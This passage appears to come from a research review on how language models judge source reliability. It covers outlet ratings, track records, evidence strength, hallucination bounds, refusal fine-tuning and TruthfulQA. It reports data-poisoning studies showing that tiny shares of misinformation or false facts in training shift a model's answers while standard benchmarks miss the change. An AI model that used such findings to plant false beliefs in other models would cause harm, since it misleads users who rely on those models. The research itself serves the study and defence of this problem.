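Training and the added instruction together removed nearly four-fifths of the repetition effect for types of source that the student hadn't seen in training. They also changed the original preferences. The agency's advantage over a table with no source shrank by more than a quarter, while its small advantage over social media users more than doubled. The researchers tested only one small model on multiple-choice questions, so the method may work less well on real web pages.

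A more basic limitation is that the student learns to be consistent with the teacher, whether or not the teacher is right. If the teacher favours an agency that has made a mistake, the student will repeat that mistake more consistently. The student may also undervalue agreement between independent sources, because after training, two users with separate tables had an effect closer to that of two users sharing one.

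### Rating outlets directly

Unlike the invented agencies and newspapers, real outlets have reputations. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' ratings of real news sites match those of professional raters. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B the text of 2,302 homepages and asked whether each outlet was reliable, without defining "reliable".

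The models' ratings matched NewsGuard's for 85% to 97% of the sites NewsGuard considers unreliable. They matched less often for the sites it considers reliable, and GPT-4o mini classified 33% of these as unreliable. Loru and colleagues suggest that some of NewsGuard's criteria, such as how a site corrects its errors, may be hard to judge from a homepage. The models' ratings also matched Media Bias/Fact Check's for more than 90% of the sites it rates high or low for credibility. The models' ratings differed from each other for the sites in between. Gemini classified about half of these as unreliable, and GPT-4o mini classified three-quarters as unreliable.

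Among outlets that NewsGuard considers reliable, all three models were much more likely to call right-leaning ones unreliable than centrist or left-leaning ones.

The researchers then gave the models only each outlet's web address, without its homepage. GPT-4o mini's F1 score fell only slightly, from 0.79 to 0.77, while Gemini's fell from 0.85 to 0.78. The models therefore got most of what they needed from the address and their training.

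For each homepage they rated, the models had to list keywords that justified the rating and words from the page that had influenced it. The keywords included "local news" and "neutral tone" for reliable sites, and "sensationalism" and "conspiracy" for unreliable ones. The words they picked from unreliable pages included "deep state" and "natural cures". Keywords that only summarised a page were much the same for both groups, so Loru and colleagues argue that tone and framing affect the models' ratings more than topic does.

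The published version, *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), compares six models with people who followed the same procedure. It concludes that the models may rely on "lexical associations and statistical priors" (links between words, and expectations learned from training text) instead of reasoning about the context. It calls the result "epistemia", the illusion of knowledge that arises when plausible wording replaces checking. In Scientific American, one of the researchers who introduced the term goes further and argues that models match people's answers for reasons that don't resemble human reasoning at all.

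The ratings and keywords don't establish this stronger claim, because a person who already knew the outlets might give the same responses. A media journalist shown only the address of InfoWars could call it unreliable and might write "conspiracy" if asked for keywords. That wouldn't show that the journalist judges websites by word associations. A useful comparison would therefore need both people who know the outlets' reputations and people who don't.

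The keywords are also weak evidence of how the models reached their ratings. The models produced them on request, and studies by Wan et al. and Schuster et al. both found that models' statements about credibility can differ from their behaviour. A model might recognise the outlet, give the rating it associates with that name, and then list words that fit the rating.

A model's training text might have included professional raters' verdicts on outlets, or discussions of them. In that case, the model's agreement with the raters would partly reflect memory of their conclusions. *Brand-as-Memory* (Liao and Cao, 2026) mentions an audit by Yang and Menczer (2025) that fits this explanation. When models were given only an outlet's name, their willingness to rate it varied with its popularity, and their ratings agreed only moderately with those of human experts.

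Loru and colleagues also let Gemini and GPT investigate 71 outlets with tools for downloading pages, searching the web and analysing text. The models searched the web for only 20% to 23% of the outlets, so they seldom did the lateral reading that professional fact-checkers rely on. But the comparison with fact-checkers isn't fair, because the researchers instructed the models not to look for other people's opinions or ratings of an outlet.

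### A familiar name on a weak article

Putting a familiar outlet's name on an article of a different quality can help separate what a model remembers about the outlet from what it reads in the article. Liao and Cao did this with vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They made screenshots of articles on everyday subjects, such as a reservoir or a rail line, under the names of eight real outlets. Four have a good reputation (the *New York Times*, Reuters, the *Guardian* and the BBC), and four have a weaker one (the *Daily Mail*, *Daily Mirror*, *The Sun* and *National Enquirer*).

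Each article had two versions with the same facts. The well-sourced version named its sources and referred to public records, while the "red-flag" version used anonymous sources and sensational language. The researchers asked the model whether this was "a credible, trustworthy news source" and compared its probabilities for "Yes" and "No".

The table shows the probability that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers "Yes", counting only "Yes" and "No" as possible answers. These probabilities are converted from the log-odds that Liao and Cao report.

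| Outlet's reputation | Well-sourced article | Red-flag article |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 99% | 83% |
| Weaker | 27% | 1% |

Both the outlet and the article mattered, but the outlet's effect was about 1.8 times as large on the log-odds scale. As a result, a red-flag article under a trusted name did better than a well-sourced one under a distrusted name. The model could distinguish well-sourced articles from red-flag ones, since its answers about whether an article cited specific sources, records or figures depended on the article and hardly at all on the outlet.

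Liao and Cao conclude that the model defers to the outlet's identity over the evidence in the article. But their main question was about the news source, not the article's claims. Reliability is a rate over many claims, so one poorly sourced article is little reason to stop considering Reuters reliable. The model preferred familiar names with all five wordings of the question they tried, although the strength of the preference varied. Asking whether the article's claims were true would test their conclusion better.

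When the researchers told the model to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet, the outlet's effect on its answers fell by 89%. Other models may respond less to such instructions. Liao and Cao describe a study of twelve language models by Khan and colleagues (2026), in which preferences for certain sources persisted even when the prompt said to ignore them.

The reputation a model remembers for an outlet can also be wrong. Qwen's ranking of the eight outlets correlated strongly with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings (0.88), although with so few outlets the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.26 to 1. But Qwen ranked the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror*, while Media Bias/Fact Check rates the *Mirror* higher.

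The researchers tested other source cues in the same way and divided each cue's effect by the effect of the article's content. A value above 1 means the cue mattered more than the content. The table shows how the values varied across seven models.

| Source cue | Lowest value | Median | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet's name | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.44 |
| Web address | 0.06 | 1.33 | 3.13 |
| Page layout | 0.21 | 0.37 | 1.12 |
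| Author's name | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| Authority quoted in the text | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

The outlet's name mattered more than the content for five of the seven models, and the web address alone mattered more than the content for four. This suggests that leaving out addresses, as Wan and colleagues did, can remove an important cue. Quoting an authority in the article had little effect on any of the models. The trusted outlets appeared in a broadsheet layout and the others in a tabloid one, which may have slightly exaggerated the effect of the names, but in Qwen2.5-VL-7B layout had a much smaller effect than the outlet's name (0.28 compared with 1.79).

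### How far a good record extends

An outlet's overall reputation can mislead a reader because reliability varies by subject. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, tested how far models extend a source's record from one subject to another. In a fictional village, two men, Oren and Teo, forecast whether the river will reach certain levels. A 20-week log shows that one was right 18 times and the other 10. Each model then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely various claims were to be true when one man or the other endorsed them.

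The claims included new river forecasts and explanations of events in the village. A recurring fever, for example, might come from conditions in the goat pens or from spirits at the burial ground. The table shows how many more points a claim received when the better forecaster endorsed it.

| Model | New river forecasts | Natural causes | Spiritual causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
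| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

If two outcomes for a river are equally likely beforehand, a forecaster who is right 90% of the time should raise the probability of the predicted outcome by about 40 percentage points more than one who is right half the time. Qwen and Sonnet came close to this difference, while GPT-5 and Llama used the forecaster's track record much less.

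GPT-5 and DeepSeek gave the better forecaster's opinion about natural causes as much extra weight as they gave his river forecasts. That may be too much, since forecasting a river well doesn't make someone an expert on fevers. Llama, by contrast, used his track record to weigh new forecasts but hardly used it for anything else, including other claims about the same river.

Most models gave the better forecaster almost no extra weight on spiritual causes, possibly because they considered these claims very unlikely to begin with, rating them between 0 and 7 when nobody endorsed them. But this doesn't fully explain the result for every model. If a claim starts at 5% and the better forecaster's 90% accuracy applies to it, his endorsement should raise it to about 32%. GPT-5 and Sonnet started near 5%, but their ratings differed by less than 4 points depending on which forecaster endorsed the claim.

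Guan checked this by asking the models to answer as residents of a village where people believe in spirits. Spiritual claims then started between 26 and 63. For Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5, the better forecaster still raised spiritual claims by only 5 to 9 points, compared with 25 or 26 for natural claims. For Qwen the gap disappeared, so its earlier result probably came from the low starting point. The figures from this version are less certain because each prompt had only one response.

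All six models gave the forecaster less of an advantage on natural causes when he credited his success to a river spirit instead of a measuring post, although his record was the same. Crediting intuition reduced the advantage about as much for Haiku and Qwen, so these two models may have responded to the lack of a method that anyone could check.

Another of Guan's experiments shows that the effect of a source can depend on the wording of its statement. The experiment used vague, meaningless statements in a New Age style, which an earlier study had attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. On a seven-point scale, people rated the statements more credible when they were attributed to the scientist (4.34) than to the spiritual leader (3.69).

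The same six models rated these statements twice, once as themselves and once in the role of participants in the earlier study. They gave the spiritual leader higher ratings in ten of these twelve tests, and the other two showed practically no difference. When Guan rewrote the statements with words from physics, the spiritual leader's ratings fell in all twelve tests. The new statements were just as meaningless, so the models seem to have responded to how well the vocabulary fit the speaker. The experiment used only two statements of each kind, so it can't show how general this pattern is.

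### Strong and weak evidence

A source's method is one kind of evidence for its claims. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested how different kinds of evidence affect a model's answers and its stated confidence in them. The table shows GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions.

| Text added to the question | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% |
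| Good evidence for the correct answer | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Good evidence, plus sentences contradicting half of it | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| The correct answer, reached by a guess or other poor reasoning | 90.2% | 88.0% |
| Altered evidence that conflicts with the correct answer | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Evidence for a different question | 86.1% | 70.0% |

A correct guess in the text improved GPT-4o's accuracy almost as much as good evidence did. When the text relied on a guess, the model reported slightly lower confidence but often still gave the guessed answer. Contradictions in the text made surprisingly little difference, perhaps because GPT-4o had already learned many of the answers and could identify the correct sentences.

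In a second test, each question came with either stronger or weaker evidence for the correct answer. The stronger evidence came from an authoritative source instead of an anonymous post, gave more detail, was more recent, or described a controlled experiment instead of a witness's observation. GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 both stated higher confidence when the evidence was stronger. Recent or experimental evidence also made them more accurate, but authoritative sources and extra detail made them less accurate.

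These results depended partly on how Kim and colleagues measured confidence. When they used the probabilities of the answer's tokens instead of the model's own estimate, stronger evidence didn't consistently raise confidence. The test also can't show whether a model would reject bad evidence for a false answer, because both the strong and the weak evidence contained the correct answer. A model could score well by copying that answer from the text without considering who gave it or why.

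### Separating wording, reputation and evidence

Several of these experiments used descriptions of evidence rather than the evidence itself. Liao and Cao's two versions of an article contained the same facts and differed only in how they presented their sources. A reference to public records is only a surface feature of the text until someone opens the records. An "authoritative source" invented for an experiment's prompt has no past accuracy to check.

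A source's reputation can be its own or that of its type of institution. The name Reuters may bring up what a model learned about that agency in training, while an invented "Civil Registry" can only suggest a type of institution. A model could rank types of source sensibly and still associate a particular newspaper with the wrong reputation, as Qwen apparently did with the *Daily Mail*.

To separate these cues from evidence, researchers could include data that the model can check. Suppose two web pages disagree about whether a drug increases the risk of a stroke. The prompt also contains the results of a sound trial, in which 20 of 10,000 patients had a stroke on the drug and 20 of 10,000 had one on a placebo. The researchers could then change one thing at a time:

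| Change to the prompt | Should the model's answer change? |
|---|---|
| Rewrite one page in a more formal style | No |
| Swap the names of the two outlets | No |
| Change the number of strokes on the drug from 20 to 60 | Yes |

If the researchers removed the trial results, swapping the outlets' names should affect the answer, because each outlet's past accuracy might be the best information left. Preferring a reputable outlet is therefore reasonable when the reader can't check the claim, but it is a mistake if that preference overrides good evidence in the prompt.

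A model might fail this second version of the test because its estimate of the outlets' reliability is wrong, or because it doesn't use a correct estimate. Guan describes Learn2Discern (Ashkinaze and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark designed to distinguish these failures. Better information about the outlets would help with the first, but a model with the second would also have to learn to use the estimate it already has.

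## What training on reliable sources does to a model's truthfulness

Developers could try training a model only on reliable text so that it wouldn't have to weigh good sources against bad ones. In pretraining, this would give the model fewer false claims to copy, but wouldn't stop it from guessing. In fine-tuning, even carefully verified text can make a model less accurate if the facts in it are new to the model.

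### Small doses of false text

The most direct way to study the effect of false text is to add it to a training corpus and measure what changes. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that Alber and colleagues did this in 2025 with medical misinformation. The misinformation made up only 0.001% of the training data, which would be 150 million tokens in a corpus of 15 trillion. Harmful completions rose by 4.8% on adversarial prompts, which are designed to provoke bad answers. Scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the increase.

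In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) compared false text with true text more closely by giving eight existing models further training on raw text that contained statements about capital cities. One copy of each model got false statements, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and another got the true versions in the same positions. The true versions were needed as a control because further training on any narrow set of text can make a model worse at other things.

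After 1,000 false statements per country, the models almost always gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one. Tian and Rizoiu then used a game to test whether the false facts affected decisions. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. A simple program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is in a particular group of four, and picks the city that best fits the answers. For any two cities, four of the seven questions include one but not the other, so the program can still find the right city if the model answers one question wrong.

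| Model | Preferred the false capital when tested directly | False capital picked in the game (after true text → after false text) | True capital picked in the game (after true text → after false text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |

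The false statements affected the game much less than the direct test, perhaps partly because the direct test closely resembled the training text, while the game required the same fact in an unfamiliar form. But they also did damage that the direct test missed. In a run with 500 statements per country, the smallest model still gave the true capital a higher probability than the false one in 15 of 33 cases. The gap in those 15 cases had shrunk from large to slight, and they produced 26 of the 63 boards on which the program switched from the true capital to the false one.

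The problem again did not show up on general benchmarks. On MMLU, a test with about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, Qwen3.5-9B's score fell by 4.4 percentage points after training on false capitals. It fell by 0.3 points less after training on true ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people for fire-related offences, and had charged only 24 over deliberately lit fires. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on the misleading posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text. The 100 passages made up 1.76% of the training tokens. They then asked the model 12 questions about the fires, and repeated the experiment three times.

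| Training text | Answers that claimed arson arrests |
|---|---|
| Misleading posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

Ten of the 12 questions didn't mention arson, and they produced 13 of the 15 false answers. The effect varied widely between runs, from 2 to 8 false answers out of 12. The misleading posts still affected the model after it stopped giving the figure of 183, as it went on describing arson arrests. In another test, posts that gave the correct figure of 24 but kept the misleading wording about arrests still led the model to claim arrests. Checking only the numbers in a source or in a model's answers would miss these errors about arrests.

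These experiments don't reveal a safe dose. The 0.001% and 1.76% figures come from different kinds of training and different measures of harm, so they aren't comparable. But an experiment in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* suggests that the first copies of a claim matter most. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on documents about 40 false facts and measured how often it treated them as true. The rate was 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a filter that cut 500 false documents to 100 would do little to reduce the harm.

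### Junk text that isn't necessarily false

Quality filters remove a lot of text because it is shallow or badly written, whether or not it is true. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested what such text does to a model. They used posts from Twitter (now X) and defined junk in two ways:

- By engagement: junk posts were short and popular, with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, replies and shares. The posts used for comparison were over 100 tokens long and had none.
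- By content: GPT-4o mini labelled posts as junk if they had superficial topics, such as conspiracy theories and exaggerated claims, or an attention-seeking style. Its labels matched those of human annotators 76% of the time.

The researchers trained four models further on different mixtures of junk and other posts, then gave them a short round of instruction training. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B then answered difficult school science questions correctly when it reasoned step by step. Before any of this training, it scored 77.2%.

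| Share of junk in the posts | Junk defined by engagement | Junk defined by content |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| 20% | 71.2% | 77.6% |
| 50% | 69.3% | 77.3% |
| 80% | 64.1% | 77.6% |
| 100% | 57.2% | 67.7% |

The definition of junk based on content is closer to unreliability, since it includes conspiracy theories. But that kind of junk had no visible effect on these scores until it made up all of the posts. Short, popular posts did more damage, although a post's popularity doesn't directly indicate that it is false.

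Xing and colleagues found that the models had begun to skip steps in their reasoning, which seems to explain the lower scores better than learning false science does. After Llama was trained entirely on junk text selected by engagement, its score fell 15 points when it reasoned step by step, but only about 5 when it answered the same questions without doing so. More training on clean text repaired only some of the damage.

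So a filter that removes junk may improve a model's answers without making its corpus more accurate. This is one reason a rise in benchmark scores after filtering is poor evidence that the filter selected reliable sources. Xing and colleagues didn't measure truthfulness itself, and they trained their models only on posts from one platform, which is very different from how developers build a corpus.

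### Why error-free text would still lead to errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model trained on a corpus with no false statements would still produce plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

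Their argument compares writing true statements with recognising them. Take all the plausible statements on a subject and divide them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Now build a test in which half of the statements come from the error-free corpus and the other half are random errors. The model "accepts" a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and "rejects" it otherwise. The central result is:

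err ≥ 2 × err_test − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, and err_test is the share of test statements that it misclassifies. The term δ is the difference between how often the model writes statements that it accepts and how often such statements appear in the corpus. The proof is short:

1. Every error that the model accepts has a probability above 1/|E|. The share of all errors that it accepts is therefore no larger than its probability of writing an accepted error.
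2. The share of the corpus that it rejects is within δ of its own probability of writing a rejected statement.
3. A rejected statement is either an error or valid. The rejected valid statements each have a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they have at most |V|/|E|.
4. Adding the share of errors it accepts to the share of the corpus it rejects therefore gives at most err + |V|/|E| + δ. Since each kind of statement makes up half of the test, this sum equals 2 × err_test.

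Each birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If a model misclassifies 10% of the test and δ is 0.02, it will write false birthdays at least 17.7% of the time (0.20 − 0.003 − 0.02).

The bound wouldn't constrain a model with a large δ, but ordinary pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the statements a model accepts appeared much more often in its output than in the corpus, it could lower its loss by scaling their probabilities down, and if they appeared much less often, by scaling them up. The pressure to match the corpus therefore also pushes the model to write about people whose birthdays it hasn't learned.

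How often this happens depends on how many facts are rare. Imagine a corpus with only ten statements about birthdays: five about Einstein, three about Darwin, and one each about two other people. Then 20% of the statements are about someone who appears only once. Alan Turing showed that this share is a good estimate of the chance that the next statement would be about somebody new. When a model that imitates the corpus writes about somebody new, it has to guess the date, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

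Ten statements are too few for a reliable estimate, but the bound becomes tighter as the corpus grows. With N statements, of which a share s concern people who appear once, Kalai and colleagues prove that with at least 99% probability:

err ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If s is 20%, N is 100 million and δ is zero, the model will get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. This assumes that users ask about each person in proportion to how often the corpus mentions them. Users who mostly ask about famous people such as Einstein will see fewer errors.

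This calculation doesn't depend on the accuracy of the sources. Kalai and Vempala (2023) stress in an earlier version of the argument, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, that the bound holds whatever the quality of the data. They also note that it covers only arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from other facts. They add that it doesn't explain why pretraining should cause errors about facts that appear several times, or about systematic subjects such as arithmetic. Models do make such errors, so rare facts can't explain all of them.

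### True facts that make a model less accurate

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for people to check, so fine-tuning looks like a better opportunity to use reliable sources. Fine-tuning on true answers nearly doubled Alpaca's truthfulness on TruthfulQA, but those answers mostly corrected well-known misconceptions. Fine-tuning on true answers about obscure facts can make a model less truthful.

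Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on factual questions with correct answers. First they tested which answers the model already had. They put each question to it in ten prompts with different examples, and collected the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples each time. That made 170 answers per question, which they used to sort the facts into four groups:

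- Highly known: the most probable answer was always right.
- Maybe known: the most probable answer was sometimes right.
- Weakly known: the most probable answer was never right, but some of the samples were.
- Unknown: all 170 answers were wrong. This group included 36% of the facts, such as which county a place called Benedict is in.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on one group at a time and tested it on new questions. They stopped training either when the model did best on a separate set of questions or after 50 passes through the data.

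| Facts used for fine-tuning | Accuracy, stopping early | Accuracy after 50 passes | Accuracy after 50 passes on facts that were highly known before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

Long training on facts that were new to the model made it fail almost half of the questions it had reliably answered before, even though every answer in the training data was correct. Training worked best on facts the model already got right some of the time, perhaps because they trained it to retrieve knowledge it had learned less firmly.

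The damage depended on how many unknown facts the model had actually learned, and it learned them much more slowly than the others. Gekhman and colleagues summarised this in a formula that fits their results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and U is the corresponding share for unknown facts. Suppose half of the training facts are known and half are unknown. Once the model has learned all the known facts and a tenth of the unknown ones, the formula gives an accuracy of 36.9 + 3.65 − 0.42 = 40.1%. If the model then learns the remaining unknown facts, the predicted accuracy falls to 36.4%.

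Long training alone doesn't explain why accuracy fell, because accuracy hardly changed when the researchers removed the unknown facts and trained for just as long. The effect also spread to other kinds of questions. For instance, learning unknown facts about the locations of places made the model worse at answering who founded a company.

Gekhman and colleagues think that fine-tuning on unknown facts teaches a model to give confident answers that its earlier training doesn't support, and that it then does the same with other questions. This fits a study they cite by Kang and colleagues (2024), which found that fine-tuned models answer unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers they saw for unfamiliar questions in training. Some wrong answers may also come from the model repeating recently learned names, since *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes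 evidence that such names become more probable even in unrelated contexts. Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, and their questions all had short answers.

### Training a model on its own text

If unfamiliar facts are the problem, a model might learn more from its own writing than from an encyclopedia. Newman and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, tested this with longer texts: biographies, summaries of books and films, and explanations of medical terms. They compared text based on Wikipedia with text that the model had written itself, and built each training set in four steps:

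1. They took the Wikipedia text on each subject, or had the model write ten texts about it.
2. Another model split each text into single claims.
3. A filter removed claims. The external filter kept those that the Wikipedia article supported. The internal filter was a linear probe that predicted whether a claim was true.
4. Another model joined the remaining claims into a new text. If none were left, the training text was a refusal, such as an apology for not knowing much about the subject.

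To keep the comparison fair, the researchers used the same number of claims about each subject in every training set. They fine-tuned three models with about 7 billion parameters each and had them write about new subjects. The table shows the percentage of the models' claims that Wikipedia supported.

| Subject and model | No fine-tuning | Wikipedia text | Wikipedia text, internal filter | Own text, external filter | Own text, internal filter |
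|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, Mistral | 29.6 | 54.9 | 66.9 | 69.5 | 76.6 |
| Biographies, Gemma | 25.5 | 36.2 | 42.6 | 57.8 | 62.1 |
| Biographies, Llama 2 | 31.6 | 32.9 | – | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| Plots, Mistral | 13.6 | 34.4 | 64.8 | 67.5 | 70.9 |
| Plots, Gemma | 28.7 | 21.4 | 36.9 | 50.9 | 52.3 |
| Plots, Llama 2 | 47.4 | 25.8 | 37.3 | 59.1 | 59.2 |
| Medical terms, Mistral | 34.6 | 56.8 | 64.1 | 60.9 | 68.8 |
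| Medical terms, Gemma | 43.6 | 44.1 | 54.8 | 54.6 | 60.7 |
| Medical terms, Llama 2 | 33.2 | 48.9 | 54.7 | 57.9 | 65.1 |

Fine-tuning on the model's own text with the internal filter gave the best results in all nine cases, although once by only a tenth of a point. Wikipedia text did worse than the model's own text with either filter in every case, and for plots it left two of the models less accurate than without fine-tuning. One figure for Llama 2 is missing because the probe rejected every claim from the Wikipedia biographies.

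The internal filter also did better than the external one on the models' own text, even though it let through more claims that Wikipedia didn't support. Newman and colleagues attribute both results to how familiar the model is with the claims it is trained on. Wikipedia contains many true claims that the model has no knowledge of, and training on them teaches it to make claims about other people without knowing whether they are true. Consistent with this, the internal filter generally helped most with subjects that rarely appear in a large public corpus.

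As a control, the researchers also trained the models on claims picked at random from the models' own texts. Most of these claims were probably false, yet training on them worked better than training on Wikipedia in six of the nine cases, which makes the result look even stranger.

The internal filter may also have succeeded partly because it led the model to write more vaguely. When Newman and colleagues examined about 100 claims on which the two filters disagreed, those that only the probe accepted tended to be less detailed. A model that learns to write "she was a politician" instead of naming her constituency and the year of her election will make fewer mistakes. The researchers controlled the number of claims but not how specific each one was.

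The models wrote much less. Mistral's biographies shrank from about 63 claims to 10 or 11, and it declined to write 29% of those requested, up from 1%. Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate of 19 supported and 44 unsupported claims in an ordinary biography, compared with about 8 supported and 2 or 3 unsupported in those Mistral did write after fine-tuning on its own filtered text.

Reliable sources were still necessary. The researchers trained the probe to recognize true claims using Wikipedia articles on a few hundred other subjects, so calling its output the model's "beliefs" somewhat overstates what it is. But the method needed far fewer articles than fine-tuning on Wikipedia did, and the benefit mostly carried over to new subjects. For example, 68.6% of Mistral's claims in biographies were supported after it had trained only on plots. One exception was Llama 2, which became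 slightly less accurate on plots after training on medical terms. The method also can't add knowledge to a model, so the best outcome on a subject the model has no knowledge of is a refusal to answer.

### Training a model to say "I don't know"

The main reply to the argument about rare facts is also that a model can refuse to answer. Kalai and colleagues themselves say that errors are inevitable only for base models, which have had no training after pretraining. A program with a list of questions and answers could recite those answers, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never be wrong. It would not match the statistics of a corpus, but later training doesn't have to preserve that match. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian and colleagues (2024) report that fine-tuning brought error rates down to about half those of Llama-2-Chat on biographies and medical questions.

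Gekhman and colleagues tried the simplest way to teach refusal, which is to replace the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know". Their training set had equal numbers of known and unknown facts. The table is calculated from their results with early stopping.

| Training answers for unknown facts | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36% | 22% | 41% |

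The second model made far fewer mistakes but also gave fewer correct answers. It avoided most of the harm from long training. Its accuracy on the questions it answered stayed at 61.8%, while the first model's fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. Both training sets contained the same unknown facts, so the difference came from the responses paired with those facts.

Most benchmarks would still rank the first model higher, because they count correct answers and treat "I don't know" as a failure. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They argue that developers who compete on such tests end up training their models to guess. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. Guessing then gains points on average only if the chance of being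 right exceeds t. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses one point, so on 100 questions Gekhman and colleagues' first model would score 43 − 57 = −14 and the second 36 − 22 = 14, putting the second model ahead.

### Which errors better sources can prevent

Choosing better sources should help most with popular misconceptions, because a model learns these by copying. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 documents call COVID vaccines dangerous. Removing ten of those 20 would lower the probability of "dangerous" from 20% to 11%, and removing all of them would leave the model no such claim to copy. Similarly, in the bushfire experiment, the corrected posts led to far fewer false claims than the misleading ones. Kalai and colleagues note that training after pretraining also reduces misconceptions and conspiracy theories, so filtering isn't the only remedy.

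Better sources can't make a model more truthful about a birthday that appears in a single obituary, because the obituary is already correct and checking it doesn't add a second mention. Strict selection might even make matters worse by discarding a small-town paper that contains the only record of somebody's life. GPT-3's filter, for example, tended to give lower scores to rural school newspapers.

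Many false claims fall between these two cases, such as an invented scandal about a minor official on one unreliable website. Removing the page from the training data would prevent the model from repeating the scandal. But the model might then answer questions about the official with a guess, unless it had also learned to respond "I don't know."

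## Reliable sources as the standard of truth in evaluations

An evaluator checking whether a model has stopped repeating an invented scandal needs to know that the scandal is false. Evaluators rarely investigate such claims themselves. They compare the model's answers with references from sources they trust, so a truthfulness score measures agreement with those references.

Suppose that a share a of a model's answers and a share r of the reference answers are true. Each question has k possible answers, and the model and the references make their mistakes independently. The model matches the reference when both are right or when both make the same mistake:

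score = a × r + (1 − a)(1 − r)/(k − 1)

If a model is right 90% of the time, the reference answers are right 97% of the time and there are 11 possible answers, the model scores 87.3%. A model that was always right would score 97%. Faulty reference answers therefore matter little when one model scores 40% and another 60%, but a lot when both score close to 97%.

### Fixed answers to questions about misconceptions

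TruthfulQA, the test that researchers used on GPT-3 and Alpaca, has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) designed it to provoke "imitative falsehoods", false answers that a model gives because they are common in its training text. When they asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model predicted seven years of bad luck.

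A claim counts as true in this test only if it is literally true of the real world. "Libras have friendly personalities" is false, even though astrologers would accept it. Lin and colleagues built the test as follows:

1. They wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly, and dropped those that GPT-3 consistently got right. This left 437.
2. They wrote 380 more questions of the same kind without trying them on GPT-3.
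3. They took true answers from Wikipedia or another listed source and added common variations.
4. They searched the web for misconceptions, superstitions and conspiracy theories to use as false answers. For a question about where Walt Disney's body is, they found claims that it is frozen or lies under a theme-park ride.

TruthfulQA gives each model answer one of 13 labels, each with a fixed score between 0 and 1. "Mostly true" scores 0.9, for example, and any answer that scores at least 0.5 counts as truthful. "I have no comment" scores 1 because it asserts nothing false, so TruthfulQA also measures how informative each answer is. The best version of GPT-3 was truthful on 58% of questions, but both truthful and informative on only 21%. A person with internet access was truthful on 94% and both truthful and informative on 87%.

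Two outside researchers helped check the references. One picked the true answer from a pair for 100 questions and disagreed with the official choice on 7% of them. The other answered questions with internet access, and 6% of those answers counted as false. Both spent less than two minutes per question, so some of these disagreements were probably their own mistakes. Lin and colleagues estimate that people who read the instructions would disagree with 2% to 6% of the paper's evaluations, and warn that very small differences between models' scores could come from the evaluation itself.
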